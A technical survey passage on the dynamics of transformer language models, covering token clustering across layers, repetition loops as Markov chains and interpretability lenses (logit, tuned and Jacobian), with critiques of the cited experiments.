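When two tokens are at right angles and β = 1, each token's attention weight is 0.73 on itself and 0.27 on the other, so the angle between them starts to close at 0.54 radians per unit of depth. With β = 10, the weight on the other token is about 0.000045. If one layer counts as one unit, the angle then closes by less than one degree over the 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B. The tokens eventually merge in both cases, but with β = 10 they take about 1,100 layers to come close together.

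*The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2026) surveys results that follow from the model. The central theorem is that, in three or more dimensions and for every β ≥ 0, all tokens converge to a single point from almost every starting arrangement. The proof uses an energy that increases as the tokens attract one another. Every path converges to an arrangement where the motion stops, and all such arrangements except the single cluster are saddles, meaning that the motion leads away from them in at least one direction. The set of starting arrangements that end at a saddle has zero volume. Because the rule is the same at every depth, the single-cluster arrangements form an attractor in the standard sense.

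How fast the tokens merge depends on normalization. If every pair of tokens starts at the same angle, the cosine ρ of that angle follows a simple equation. When the model projects tokens back to the sphere after attention (Post-LN), 1 − ρ eventually shrinks like e^(−2s) with depth s. GPT and Llama models instead normalize the input to attention (Pre-LN), and 1 − ρ then shrinks only like 1/s². At these rates, going from depth 10 to depth 20 divides 1 − ρ by about 485 million under Post-LN and by 4 under Pre-LN. Under Pre-LN, the running sum keeps getting longer, so an update of the same size turns it by a smaller and smaller angle.

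When attention is sharp, the single cluster may not matter for any stack that people build. If the tokens start in well-separated groups, each group contracts within a depth proportional to β. The groups then stay almost still for a depth that grows exponentially in β. This state is called metastable, meaning that it is long-lived but not an attractor. Eventually the two closest groups merge while the rest barely move, and the process repeats. Rigollet regards the long-lived groups as useful because tokens that have all merged can no longer be distinguished.

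A long text can cause merging even within one layer. When β is fixed and the number of tokens n is large, each token's attention weights are close to 1/n, so every token receives nearly the same average. Rigollet describes a sharp threshold when β = γ ln n and all pairs have cosine ρ. As n grows, the outputs of one attention layer all align if γ is below 1/(1 − ρ), which is 2 for ρ = 0.5, and keep their original angles if γ is above it. Some long-context models make attention sharper in proportion to the logarithm of the text length.

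### From the sphere to GPT-2

The clustering theorem assumes unlimited depth and identical layers, each with one attention head, identity matrices for the query, key and value, and no feed-forward network. It also assumes no causal mask, so tokens attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. According to Farid's review of later work, clustering results still hold with a causal mask. The first token then attends only to itself, so it never moves in the model on the sphere.

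The learned matrices can change the outcome completely. With a single token and no normalization, attention maps the token's vector x to Vx, where V is the value matrix. If V is the identity, dx/ds = x and the vector grows without limit, but if V is minus the identity, it shrinks to zero. Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding*, generalize this to many tokens. They give conditions on the matrices under which all tokens shrink to zero, and others under which they grow without limit or never get closer to each other. They criticize earlier work for unrealistic assumptions about the parameters, although their own theory keeps the weights constant and omits normalization and feed-forward networks. When they removed normalization and feed-forward networks from a trained GPT-2, the vectors grew as in the divergent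 case. In a complete 24-layer model whose matrices they had constrained during training, groups of tokens moved in similar directions in the later layers.

*Homogenized Transformers* (2026) lets the weights differ between layers by drawing the matrices independently for each layer and head. The resulting limit again includes noise, which is independent from layer to layer, along with a common drift. The paper acknowledges that the matrices are exactly independent only before training. Leaving out the feed-forward networks remains a serious omission, because they act on each token separately and can push apart two tokens that attention has drawn together.

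Rigollet reproduces histograms of the dot products between tokens in ALBERT, a pretrained language model. These concentrate near 1 in deeper layers, as the theorem would suggest. But ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, which makes it unusually close to the theory.

Farid tested GPT-2, whose layers all have their own weights. For each of its twelve blocks, he scaled every token's vector to length 1, averaged the vectors and took the length of the average. This number is 1 if all tokens point in the same direction and 0 if they cancel out. For sixteen tokens at right angles to each other, it is 0.25. Over 20 prompts, he found:

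| | Start of the stack | Through the stack |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 with random weights** | 0.19 | rises to 0.80 |
| **Trained GPT-2** | 0.81 | stays between 0.76 and 0.87 |

The random network behaves roughly as the idealized model predicts, even though its layers differ. In the trained network, tokens are already aligned at the bottom of the network and their alignment changes little after that, which doesn't match the prediction. Both networks have similar alignment values at the last layer, so someone who looked only there might conclude that attention had gathered the tokens in both.

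The square of Farid's number is the average cosine over all pairs of tokens, including each token paired with itself. A value of 0.8 means an average cosine of 0.64, so the tokens are far from a single point. This value could arise if every token's vector contained the same large component, even if the rest of each vector was different. The measure also cannot count clusters, so it does not rule out several long-lived ones. Farid suggests that the learned matrices and feed-forward networks may keep tokens from converging, much as different natural speeds keep coupled pendulums from swinging together, but has not tested this.

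### Generation as a Markov chain

On the token axis, the idealization starts from a description that is already exact. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. With the whole context s_n as the state, Farid writes generation as

y ~ softmax( z(s_n) / T ),  s_(n+1) = s_n followed by y,

where z(s_n) is the list of logits for the next token and T is the temperature. No part of the network has to be left out. But because a growing context never returns to an earlier state, the chain has no stationary distribution, the long-run share of time in each state on which much of the classical theory relies.

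If a model sees only the latest 1,024 tokens, its text generation is a Markov chain with finitely many states, about 10^4814 for GPT-2's vocabulary. Softmax gives every token a positive probability at any temperature above zero, so 1,024 steps can lead from any window to any other. The chain therefore has exactly one stationary distribution, and the prompt's influence eventually fades. Under greedy decoding, each window determines the next. Because there are finitely many windows, one must eventually recur, and from then on the text repeats forever. But this counting argument allows about 10^4814 steps before the repetition begins, so it cannot explain why real models start to repeat themselves within a few hundred tokens.

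One of Farid's GPT-2 runs repeated the ten-token sentence "He was a man of great wealth and power." After five repetitions and after six, the last ten tokens are the same but the contexts differ in length, so there is no cycle in the full state space. If we keep only the recent tokens, the text follows a closed cycle that nearby texts may fall into, and it makes sense to speak of an attractor.

The discarded part still affects what happens next, because the model becomes more confident with each repetition. Its effect also appears in the hidden states. Farid measured the distance between final-layer states one period apart, divided by the typical length of a state. In GPT-2, the median fell from 0.51 in the first cycle to 0.013 in the twelfth, then stayed near 0.01 without reaching zero. The path is nearly closed but keeps drifting as the context grows.

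### Leaving a repetition loop

Farid uses the Markov chain to calculate how likely a sampler is to leave such a loop. At each position, the token that continues the loop has the highest logit. Let Δ be the gap between that logit and a competitor's. The softmax formula gives

probability of staying = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−Δ/T)),

where the sum runs over all competitors. With one competitor and a gap of 2, the probability of leaving is 0.119 at T = 1, 0.018 at T = 0.5 and 0.00034 at T = 0.25. The natural logarithms are about −2.1, −4.0 and −8.0, while 1/T takes the values 1, 2 and 4.

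Over a full cycle, the smallest gap dominates at low temperature. If r is the probability of leaving during one cycle, then

ln r ≈ ln m − Δ_min/T,

where m is the number of exits that share the smallest gap, usually one. The logarithm of the escape probability falls linearly in 1/T, and the slope is the gap. Chemists know this relation as the Arrhenius law for reaction rates, and physicists use it for a particle that random jolts eventually knock out of a well. The gap in logits corresponds to the height of the barrier. A particle has to climb the barrier gradually, though, whereas a sampler leaves in one jump.

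Farid acknowledges that the law follows almost directly from the softmax. The change in the gap from one cycle to the next has to be measured. To do this, he ran GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, another small open model, with greedy decoding for 320 tokens on 40 prompts. In each model, 37 runs ended in a loop. The median smallest gap in GPT-2 rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth, so at T = 0.5 the factor e^(−Δ/T) falls from 0.49 to 0.009 and then to 0.0007.

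Whether a loop can last forever depends on how this growth continues. If the gap grew by a fixed amount in every cycle, the escape probabilities would shrink so quickly that, at any temperature, the sampler might never leave. If the gap levels off, the sampler eventually leaves with probability 1, though the average wait grows exponentially in 1/T. Farid also finds an intermediate case, in which the gap grows like γ times the logarithm of the number of cycles and loops can last forever only at temperatures below γ. The seminar group's dispute about whether the probability of a long sequence must fall to zero depended on the same distinction.

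A curve that levels off fitted best for 21 of 36 GPT-2 loops and 26 of 37 Pythia loops. A real model's logits are also bounded, so the gap cannot grow forever. Whether a loop seems permanent in practice therefore depends on how long one observes it. The median temperature at which a GPT-2 loop has a 50% chance of surviving falls from 0.67 for one cycle to 0.40 for 1,024 cycles.

Farid computed the escape probabilities and the gaps from the same logits, so comparing them tests the low-temperature approximation, not the softmax itself. Where the escape probability was small enough to fit a line, the slope differed from the measured gap by a median of 6.9% in GPT-2. At temperatures around 0.5, many competitors contribute, and the single-exit formula overestimates the half-survival temperature by a median of 37%. A sampler that raised the temperature whenever it detected a loop cut the share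 of GPT-2 texts ending in exact loops from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive. Farid attributes this to the repeated text remaining in the context, which changing the temperature cannot alter.

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, removes both the randomness and the growing context. The model reads a fixed prompt followed by a single vector. The next vector is the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their next-token probabilities. In the earlier example, it would be 0.44 times the embedding of "all" plus 0.33 times that of "the", and so on. For the small open model Qwen2.5-0.5B, this gives a deterministic, autonomous map on vectors of 896 numbers, so the classical definitions apply without adjustment. Depending on the temperature and a fixed vector added inside the network, the output either settles into a repeating text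 or moves irregularly with a positive finite-time Lyapunov exponent. Jones proved that the full network has an attracting orbit of period 8, using arithmetic that keeps strict bounds on rounding errors, but the evidence for chaos is numerical. Jones stresses that ordinary generation with a growing context is a different system, so these attractors are properties of the trained network's weights when it is run in this unusual way.

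### Equations on one axis, tests on the other

Zhang, Dong and Li (2025), in *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models*, propose one framework for the entire process of generation. The state moves downhill on a "semantic potential" V while the context, through a function g, pushes it around. Their discrete equation is

h(l+1) = h(l) + Δs · [ −∇V(h(l)) + g(h(l), u(l)) ],

where Δs is the step size and u the input from the context. The index l counts layers. They match the downhill term to the feed-forward network, g to attention and the step size to normalization, so the equation describes one token's path up the stack.

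The measurements are all on the token axis. Zhang and colleagues generated 100-token texts and computed three quantities from the final-layer states: C, the average token step; Q, a measure of how well the states separate into clusters; and P, a summary of the gaps and loops in the cloud of points. The mismatch is clearest in their continuity assumption, which requires layer steps to be small compared with the hidden state. They test it by checking that C is lower than for shuffled states, but layer steps can be large while token steps are small, as in the first case of the toy example. The final-layer states of a standard transformer also do not directly influence one another, so a potential acting on one of them could not produce the next.

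The equation would be hard to refute even with data from the right axis, because for any path and any V, one can choose g to account for whatever motion the downhill term does not. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they describe V as a construct that they infer from behaviour and cannot derive from the weights.

The paper's evidence for attractors has a different weakness. Q and P depend only on which points are in the cloud, not on their order. A text that alternated between two clusters at every token would get the same Q as one that settled in the first cluster and later moved to the second. Shuffling the states in time should therefore leave Q unchanged, yet the paper reports a significant difference from a shuffled baseline.

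C depends on order. The main regression links larger steps to higher perplexity, with a coefficient of +0.015 for the logarithm of perplexity. In the table of control experiments, however, the coefficient is −0.96 for the unshuffled data. After shuffling it is −0.55 and still significant, although the text says that it falls to nearly zero. A controller that lowered the temperature after large steps cut perplexity from 48.5 to 14.6, but lower temperatures generally make text more predictable anyway. In five longer runs, the average improvement was 1.90, with a spread of 3.66. Testing the layer equation of Zhang and colleagues would require analysis across layers, which they list as an open problem.

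## Reading intermediate layers with the logit lens and later lenses

Distances and equations describe how a state moves up the layers, but not what it contains. To find out, researchers use methods called lenses, which decode the states between the embedding and the top layer into words.

### Stopping the model early

The simplest method is the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to a state that has not reached the last layer:

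logit lens of h(t, l) = softmax( W_U · norm( h(t, l) ) ).

Here norm is the model's final normalization and W_U is the output matrix, with one row per vocabulary token. At the top layer, the formula gives the model's actual prediction. At earlier layers, it gives the prediction that would result if every remaining layer added nothing.

*Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b* (2023) works through the prompt "The capital of Germany is" in a model with 32 layers, which the post numbers from 0 to 31. At the last token, "is", the decoded words change as follows:

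| Layer | What the lens gives |
|---|---|
| First layer | "nt", as in "isn't" |
| 11 | "Metropol" and "град", both related to "city" |
| 14 | relevant words in English |
| 19 | first signs of "Berlin" |
| 20 | "Berlin", below 1% |
| 24 | "Berlin", 96% |
| 24 to 31 | "Berlin" loses some probability to words such as "a", "the" and "home" |

The first guess depends on little more than the word "is". The last layers make the prediction less certain than it was at an intermediate layer, since the sentence could also continue "The capital of Germany is a…" or "is home to…".

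nostalgebraist (2020) introduced the method in *interpreting GPT*, an online post about the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers. The post concluded that the decoded distributions gradually converge to the final one, often getting close to it long before the top layer. They may be nonsense in the earliest layers, then become shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then better guesses. For the fragment "aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". The distributions converge to the model's own output, which may be wrong. After "model with 175", for example, the guess was "million" and then settled on a comma, although the text continued with "billion".

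One of the post's examples doesn't fit well with the idea that predictions form gradually across layers. The prompt starts with a sentence saying that when people say plasma, they sometimes mean a state of matter. It then begins a second sentence, "Other times, when people say plasma", to test whether the model repeats the word. GPT-2 correctly predicts the repeated "plasma", but the word ranks far below the top prediction until the very last layers.

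nostalgebraist also explained why the lens might work at all. Each layer adds to a running sum, and training discourages large weights, so the model has little reason to change the meaning of its coordinates from layer to layer. But a different model could rotate its vectors at every layer, take the rotation into account in the next, and compute exactly the same outputs. The logit lens would then produce nonsense in the middle of the network. A word that the lens fails to find may still be there in another form.

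### A correction for each layer

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) report in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other open models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and a small OPT model, its top prediction was often the input token rather than a plausible next token.

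Belrose and colleagues also found that the logit lens favours certain tokens. They averaged its predictions over many positions and compared the result with the average final prediction. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, whereas the final predictions of a very small and a much larger Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. If a lens gives "the" an average probability of 40% in the middle layers and the final layer gives it 5%, anyone could predict the direction of the revision without seeing the text. They argue that such a path can't represent a rational observer updating on evidence, because a rational observer's beliefs should not move in a direction known in advance.

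Their tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer:

tuned lens of h(t, l) = logit lens of ( A_l h(t, l) + b_l ).

The matrix A_l translates the coordinates of layer l into those of the last layer, and the vector b_l approximates what later layers add on average. Belrose and colleagues keep the model's weights fixed and train A_l and b_l to make the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. The corrected predictions have much less bias and lower perplexity, which falls from layer to layer.

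The training target also makes the tuned lens harder to interpret. Because the lens is trained to predict the model's final output, it can learn to use any pattern in an early state that helps, whether or not later layers use that pattern. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by finding the directions that most influence the lens and removing them from the model's hidden states. Removing these directions also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output, which suggests that the lens relies on much of the same information as the model.

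### Revisions and new predictions

Both lenses turn a path through the layers into a series of provisional guesses about one next token. In the Miles Davis grid, decoding the column at "plays" gives four guesses about the next word, which is "the". The model never computes the lower three, which are the researcher's estimates of what it would predict if it stopped at those layers. All four guesses come from a single forward pass, before any program has picked the next token.

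Decoding the top layer from left to right instead gives final predictions for four different words: "Davis", "plays", "the" and "trumpet". A change in the top-ranked word going up a column means the model has revised its prediction, whereas changes along the row usually occur because there is a new word to predict. The row would therefore vary even if the model never revised a prediction.

*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) gives an idea of how large the jumps between successive outputs are. Hu connected two vocabulary tokens whenever their input embeddings were similar enough, then checked how often successive tokens in text generated by six open models were connected. Only 0.07% to 9.1% of pairs were, depending on the model. In five of the six models, shuffling the tokens of a text produced more connected pairs than the original order did, so successive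 outputs were no more alike by this measure than outputs in random order. The measure compares fixed embeddings, so it doesn't show how close the hidden states are along a row.

### How gradual is the refinement?

"Refinement" can mean that predictions get closer to the final one on average as depth increases, or, more strongly, that each individual prediction improves step by step. The falling perplexities in the tuned lens experiments support only the weaker claim, because an average can fall smoothly while individual predictions change abruptly.

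*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports how often each lens ranks the correct next token first in a 12-layer model. It also gives the share of tokens for which this first happens at each layer. The last row of the table adds up these shares.

| | Embedding | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, logit lens** | 0.7% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 10.8% | 29.5% |
| **Correct, tuned lens** | 3.5% | 9.0% | 11.7% | 19.0% | 34.9% |
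| **Correct at this depth or earlier, tuned lens** | 3.5% | 9.7% | 13.7% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

The tuned lens ranks the correct token first in at least one layer up to layer 10 for 40.2% of tokens, but at layer 10 itself for only 34.9%. For about one in eight of the tokens it had guessed correctly, the guess is therefore wrong at layer 10. Paths also differ widely between tokens. "Lincoln" after "Abraham" ranks first from the first layer, while "moon" overtakes "planet" only at the eleventh.

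In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) measures the layer at which the final prediction becomes the logit lens's top token and stays there. Oskin trained nine 12-layer models the size of the smallest GPT-2, five of which were usable. With the layers numbered from 0 to 11, the final prediction settled at layer 9.2 on average. At 39% of positions it settled only at the last layer, so the other positions must have settled at about layer 8 on average. Hu also finds late settling in most of the six larger models.

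A late settling point doesn't always mean a large late change. If two tokens have probabilities of 30% and 29%, a tiny update can swap their ranks. The result also depends on the lens. In two models with 32 billion parameters, the learned lens in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) ranked the final token first about 20% of the time at layer 1, while the logit lens almost never did until the last phase.

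Part of that early success may come from common words. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to four models as they predicted words from Wikipedia. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer but only about a third of the final predictions. Later layers overturned almost 80% of those early guesses. They overturned nearly every first guess that was outside the thousand most frequent tokens. Gupta and colleagues call this "guess-then-refine", but later layers replace most of the early guesses rather than refine them.

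The lens itself could produce such guesses, because if an early state contained nothing useful, training would push the vector b_l towards the average output distribution, which favours common tokens. Gupta and colleagues ran checks on the tuned lens and concluded that their results reflect information in the early layers.

Gupta and colleagues also found support that doesn't depend on a lens. In multiple-choice questions, the valid answers, A to D, first rise to the top of the lens's ranking, and then the top answer switches among them. To test this division, they copied in the state at the answer position from a different task, which required the answer "positive" or "negative". The model still answered with a letter when they copied the state at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a late layer. By the later layers, the model had evidently stopped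 identifying the set of permitted answers.

The hidden states in a column also depend on the columns to its left. Kongmanee (2025) gave GPT-2 questions with several documents, only some of which were relevant. The number of layers between the first correct guess and the final settled one was greatest when the relevant information was in the middle of the text.

### Computation the logit lens misses

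Oskin argues that the answer appears late because most of the model's computation happens in directions that the logit lens does not read. As evidence, Oskin converts what each part of a layer adds into logits and measures their angle to the model's final logits. Attention's contributions are 75 to 96 degrees from the final logits at every layer. The feedforward networks' contributions stay near 85 degrees through most of the model, then fall to about 55 degrees at the top. The last few feedforward networks supply nearly all of the answer's score.

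According to Oskin, this arrangement protects the prediction. Attention averages vectors from different positions, so it would blend predictions of different words if those vectors contained next-token predictions. Rotating attention's value vectors 10 degrees towards the output directions harmed the model 64 times as much as rotating them 10 degrees in a random direction. The ratio fell to 1.05 when each position kept its own rotated value instead of receiving an average, so the damage comes from mixing across tokens.

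The rotation experiment is stronger evidence than the angles. An update at 90 degrees to the final logits doesn't favour the final answer, but it can still change the scores of many other tokens. With 50,257 output rows in 768 dimensions, few or no directions are at right angles to all of them. The phrase "directions the lens does not read" is therefore too strong if taken literally, since the lens decodes these updates into words that have little to do with the eventual prediction.

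Oskin also trained models in which every layer had to decode to the final answer. Perplexity rose from 19 to 28 as training pushed the layers harder to match the final distribution. A milder requirement that constrained only the angle left perplexity almost unchanged at 19.5, but the feedforward networks then added 9,103 to the answer's score while attention subtracted 8,113. The lens path of such a model looks settled from the start, even though its layers make large changes that mostly cancel.

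### The J-lens and words the model has not written

The logit lens and the tuned lens are both about the token that comes next. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find words that a state makes the model more likely to produce either now or later. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here, each entry gives the rate at which one number in a top-layer state changes when one number in an earlier state changes slightly. The researchers at Anthropic averaged these tables over a thousand texts, over positions t, and over the same and all later positions t′:

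J_l = average of ∂h(t′, L) / ∂h(t, l), with t′ ≥ t,

J-lens of h(t, l) = softmax( W_U · norm( J_l h(t, l) ) ).

If J_l leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. Otherwise it replaces the remaining layers with their average linear effect.

In one experiment, the researchers told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about an old painting that "hung crookedly". They decoded the column at "ook", the middle of "crookedly". The J-lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" at lower layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the last few layers "edly", the token that the model wrote next. "Nine" and "seven" are steps in the separate calculation, not provisional guesses about "edly".

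*J-Space* (2026) compares the logit lens and the J-lens on one prompt, "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", in Google's 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. The logit lens first shows completions such as "been" and "not", then "spider" and "legs" after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layers 22 to 24, followed by "legs" and "claws" at layer 25. Gurnee and colleagues report that the tuned lens tends to skip such intermediate ideas and predict the output directly, which is what its training rewards.

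Even when the words appear in a sensible order, the model may not be using them in that order. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) examined prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the last column, the J-lens gives "Texas" at layer 25 and then "Austin", which looks like two steps of reasoning. "Texas" is also readable at a much lower layer in the "Dallas" column. Replacing the state or country in that earlier column could redirect the answer in 92% to 98% of cases, but the model did not use the copy in the last column. The step from "Texas" to "Austin" thus appears along the layers of one column, while the information that matters comes from another column through attention.

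The two lenses also suggest different ways to edit a state. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes the logit lens as mainly a tool for decoding and says that it largely lacks uses for intervention. Zahedi and colleagues found a clear use. Given a list of countries and capitals ending in "Q: France" and "A:", they could push the last state towards "Tokyo" or replace France with Japan in the "France" column:

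| Edit | Logit-lens direction | J-lens direction |
|---|---|---|
| Push the last state towards a new capital | works for at least 90% of items from layer 7 | reaches 90% only from layer 28 |
| Replace the country in its own column | 2% success at layer 20 | 73% success at layer 20 |

The logit-lens direction passes almost unchanged up its own column to the output. The J-lens direction is better for changing what later columns read. Replacing these directions stops working after layer 21 or 22, because later columns have already read the information they use by then. Replacing the J-lens direction also failed for antonyms and translations, where the J-lens did not show the word at its own position.

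### When the J-lens fails

Averaging makes the J-lens general but inaccurate. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average Jacobian would be the best linear predictor of later top-layer states if hidden states were normally distributed. Real hidden states are not normally distributed. In Oskin's models, the average slope of a layer and the best linear description of its output had a cosine similarity of only 0.44 on real states, compared with 0.98 on artificial, normally distributed states with the same mean and covariance. Yan and colleagues found the largest errors in early layers, where more nonlinear computation remains. This agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' observation that J-lens readouts are mostly noise in the first third of a model.

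The average also gives unequal weight to different future tokens. Yan and colleagues measured how strongly a change at one position affects the top state at another. A small share of position pairs accounts for most of the effect. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or a near neighbour, and others involve a few special positions that influence, or depend on, many different positions. Building the lens from only the strongest 10% to 20% of positions made it better at finding the correct intermediate concepts.

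An independent replication of the J-lens on GPT-2 failed. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's final predicted token across 60 prompts. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, with a virtual tie at the other. In the small model's early layers, the J-lens's median rank for that token was in the thousands, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43. This test favours a lens designed for the next token, but the J-lens also did worse on each of the five tokens after that.

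The replication also revealed two ways in which a lens can appear to succeed:

- Both lenses add the same fixed score to each token, and this score has a correlation of about 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Removing it worsened the logit lens's median rank at the lowest layer from 43 to 910, and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. The J-lens still lost, but much of the early success of both lenses had come from common tokens.
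- Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in J_l made the J-lens win at seven of 11 layers. But it then gave only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. The surviving entries belonged to two coordinates of GPT-2's hidden states that are known to take extreme values.

The replication used at most 150 texts to build the lens, compared with a thousand in the original work, although increasing the number from 30 to 150 had made little difference. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. The result is therefore evidence against the J-lens being a general improvement, but it does not undermine the experiments on larger models. Even on larger models, the advantage can be small. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used both lenses to look in the hidden states of the Italian model Minerva-7B for correct answers that the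 model did not output. The J-lens detected 25 cases and the logit lens detected 21 of them. The logit lens missed the other four because it ranked the answer 17th to 21st, outside the cutoff of 10, while the J-lens ranked it 8th or 9th.

### What one state reveals about later tokens

Researchers had already looked for later tokens in single hidden states before the J-lens. In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal, Sun and colleagues took one hidden state from GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and tried to recover what the model would predict beyond the next token. At some layers, they matched those predictions more than 48% of the time. A single column can therefore contain information about several later token positions.

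This need not mean that the model plans. Someone who reads "New" and expects "York" can also guess "City" without having prepared for it. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something at position t that is useless for the next token but helps later. In the "breadcrumbs" explanation, the features that help with the next token happen to help with later ones too. The study compared ordinarily trained models with models whose training gave earlier positions no credit for helping later predictions. On an artificial task, the comparison gave clear evidence of pre-caching. On ordinary text, the results fitted breadcrumbs better, although pre-caching increased with model size.

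More recent experiments change the supposed plan and observe how the text changes. In one experiment described in *J-Space*, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude continue a poem after "The soldier marched into the night". The J-lens showed "fight", a possible rhyme, before the model had written the next line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the edit affected the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

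Zahedi and colleagues looked further ahead, at answers that follow step-by-step reasoning. Before Gemma 3 4B wrote any reasoning, the correct answer was already the top decoded word somewhere in the grid for 89% to 92% of questions that required looking up a fact, and for 39% to 63% of questions that required several steps. Wrong alternatives reached the top in at most 5% of cases. But in ordering puzzles, the answer became readable only as the model wrote its final reasoning steps, so the model seems to need to write out its intermediate results for those puzzles.

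## Measurements of the path through layers

Lenses translate the states in a column into words. Other researchers treat the column as a curve and measure how long its steps are, how sharply it turns and how close the curves of different prompts lie. They also move a state off its curve, and some report that it returns, which they compare to an attractor.

### Longer vectors, longer steps

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recorded the last token's state in Llama 3.1 8B for 1,000 short passages from Wikipedia. The model has 32 layers and states of 4,096 numbers. They took one reading before attention and one before the feedforward network in each layer, so each path has 64 points.

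Hidden states and the steps between them both get longer with depth, and the steps grow fastest in the last third of the model. Yet neighbouring states point in increasingly similar directions. This can happen because a sideways step of a given length turns a longer vector by a smaller angle. For example, a sideways step of 3 turns a vector of length 4 by 37 degrees, while a sideways step of 10 turns a vector of length 100 by only 6 degrees.

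Individual coordinates are also stable. Across the passages, the correlation between a coordinate's values at successive readings is typically above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and rises later. The hidden state is a running sum, which produces such correlations by itself. Even if a layer added random numbers unrelated to a coordinate's value, the correlation would exceed 0.8 as long as their variance was less than 56% of the coordinate's. Fernando and Guitchounts find the stability unexpected, since nothing in the architecture gives a single coordinate a meaning, but their paper has no untrained model for comparison.

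Fernando and Guitchounts also plot each coordinate against its own slope and count about 10.7 rotations per path, compared with roughly none when the layers are shuffled. They liken these loops to unstable periodic orbits, a claim their later conference version leaves out. However, any quantity that rises and falls smoothly traces loops in such a plot, and a periodic orbit has to return to the same state under the same rule.

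To draw the path, they trained a network to compress each state to two numbers and reconstruct it. The average path curves at first and then straightens. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, measured straightness in the full space for more than 30 models. They rescale every step to length 1, lay the steps end to end, and compare the number of steps with the distance covered:

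line-shape score = L / ‖ Σ_l u(t, l) / ‖u(t, l)‖ ‖,

where u(t, l) is the update at layer l. A straight path scores 1. If every step is at right angles to all the others, the score is √L, or 5.7 for 32 layers. Trained models averaged 4.25 and models with random weights 6.54. In a 32-layer model, 4.25 corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.025 between two steps. Training makes the path straighter, but it remains much closer to a series of right-angled turns than to a line.

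In most trained models, the length of the hidden state grew by a roughly constant factor per layer, whereas in untrained models the steps between layers were all about the same length. Training therefore produces the exponential growth, which affects almost every other measurement of the path through layers.

### Bundles of prompts and a noise term

Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, compared the paths of different texts. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token chunks and followed the last token of each through GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions. The paths form a bundle, all travelling a long way in a common direction, and the differences between chunks are small compared with that distance.

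To find out how many dimensions matter, Sarfati and colleagues kept only the K directions in which the states varied most after each layer. With K = 256, the final prediction differed from the model's original prediction by only about 10% as much as predictions for unrelated texts differ from each other. These directions rotate gradually from layer to layer, so no fixed set of 256 would work for every layer. The researchers therefore describe the paths as following a curved surface of about 256 dimensions.

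They then predict a state k layers ahead from the current one:

h(l+k) = R(l+k) Λ R(l)ᵀ h(l) + w.

Here R(l)ᵀ expresses the state in terms of the main axes of the cloud of states at layer l. The matrix Λ scales each axis to match the change in the cloud's spread along it, and R(l+k) rotates the result to the cloud's axes at the later layer. The noise term w is normally distributed with mean zero and a variance of about 0.64·e^(0.18(l+k)) in each coordinate, or about 48 at layer 24.

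The noise term w describes the spread between prompts, not randomness in the model. A forward pass is deterministic, as Sarfati and colleagues stress, so the same chunk follows the same path every time. But two chunks can have similar last-token states at layer 12 and separate later, because attention reads different earlier columns. The formula uses only the last token's state, so it predicts similar later states for both, and w has to cover the difference. The noise term does not measure how one prompt's path would respond to a disturbance.

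The formula describes the cloud better than it describes individual paths. A linear classifier could barely distinguish predicted states from real ones, with accuracies between 46% and 61%. This is a weak test, because R and Λ by construction give the predicted cloud the same spread in every direction as the real one. The classifier would fail just as badly if each chunk's predicted state were the real final state of a different chunk.

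The variance formula also depends only on the target layer, so a prediction of layer 24 would be as inaccurate from layer 23 as from layer 12. In a true diffusion, noise builds up with every step. Sarfati and colleagues turn their formula into a diffusion equation with continuous depth, but that equation adds a variance of only about 8 between layers 23 and 24, a sixth of what the original fit gives.

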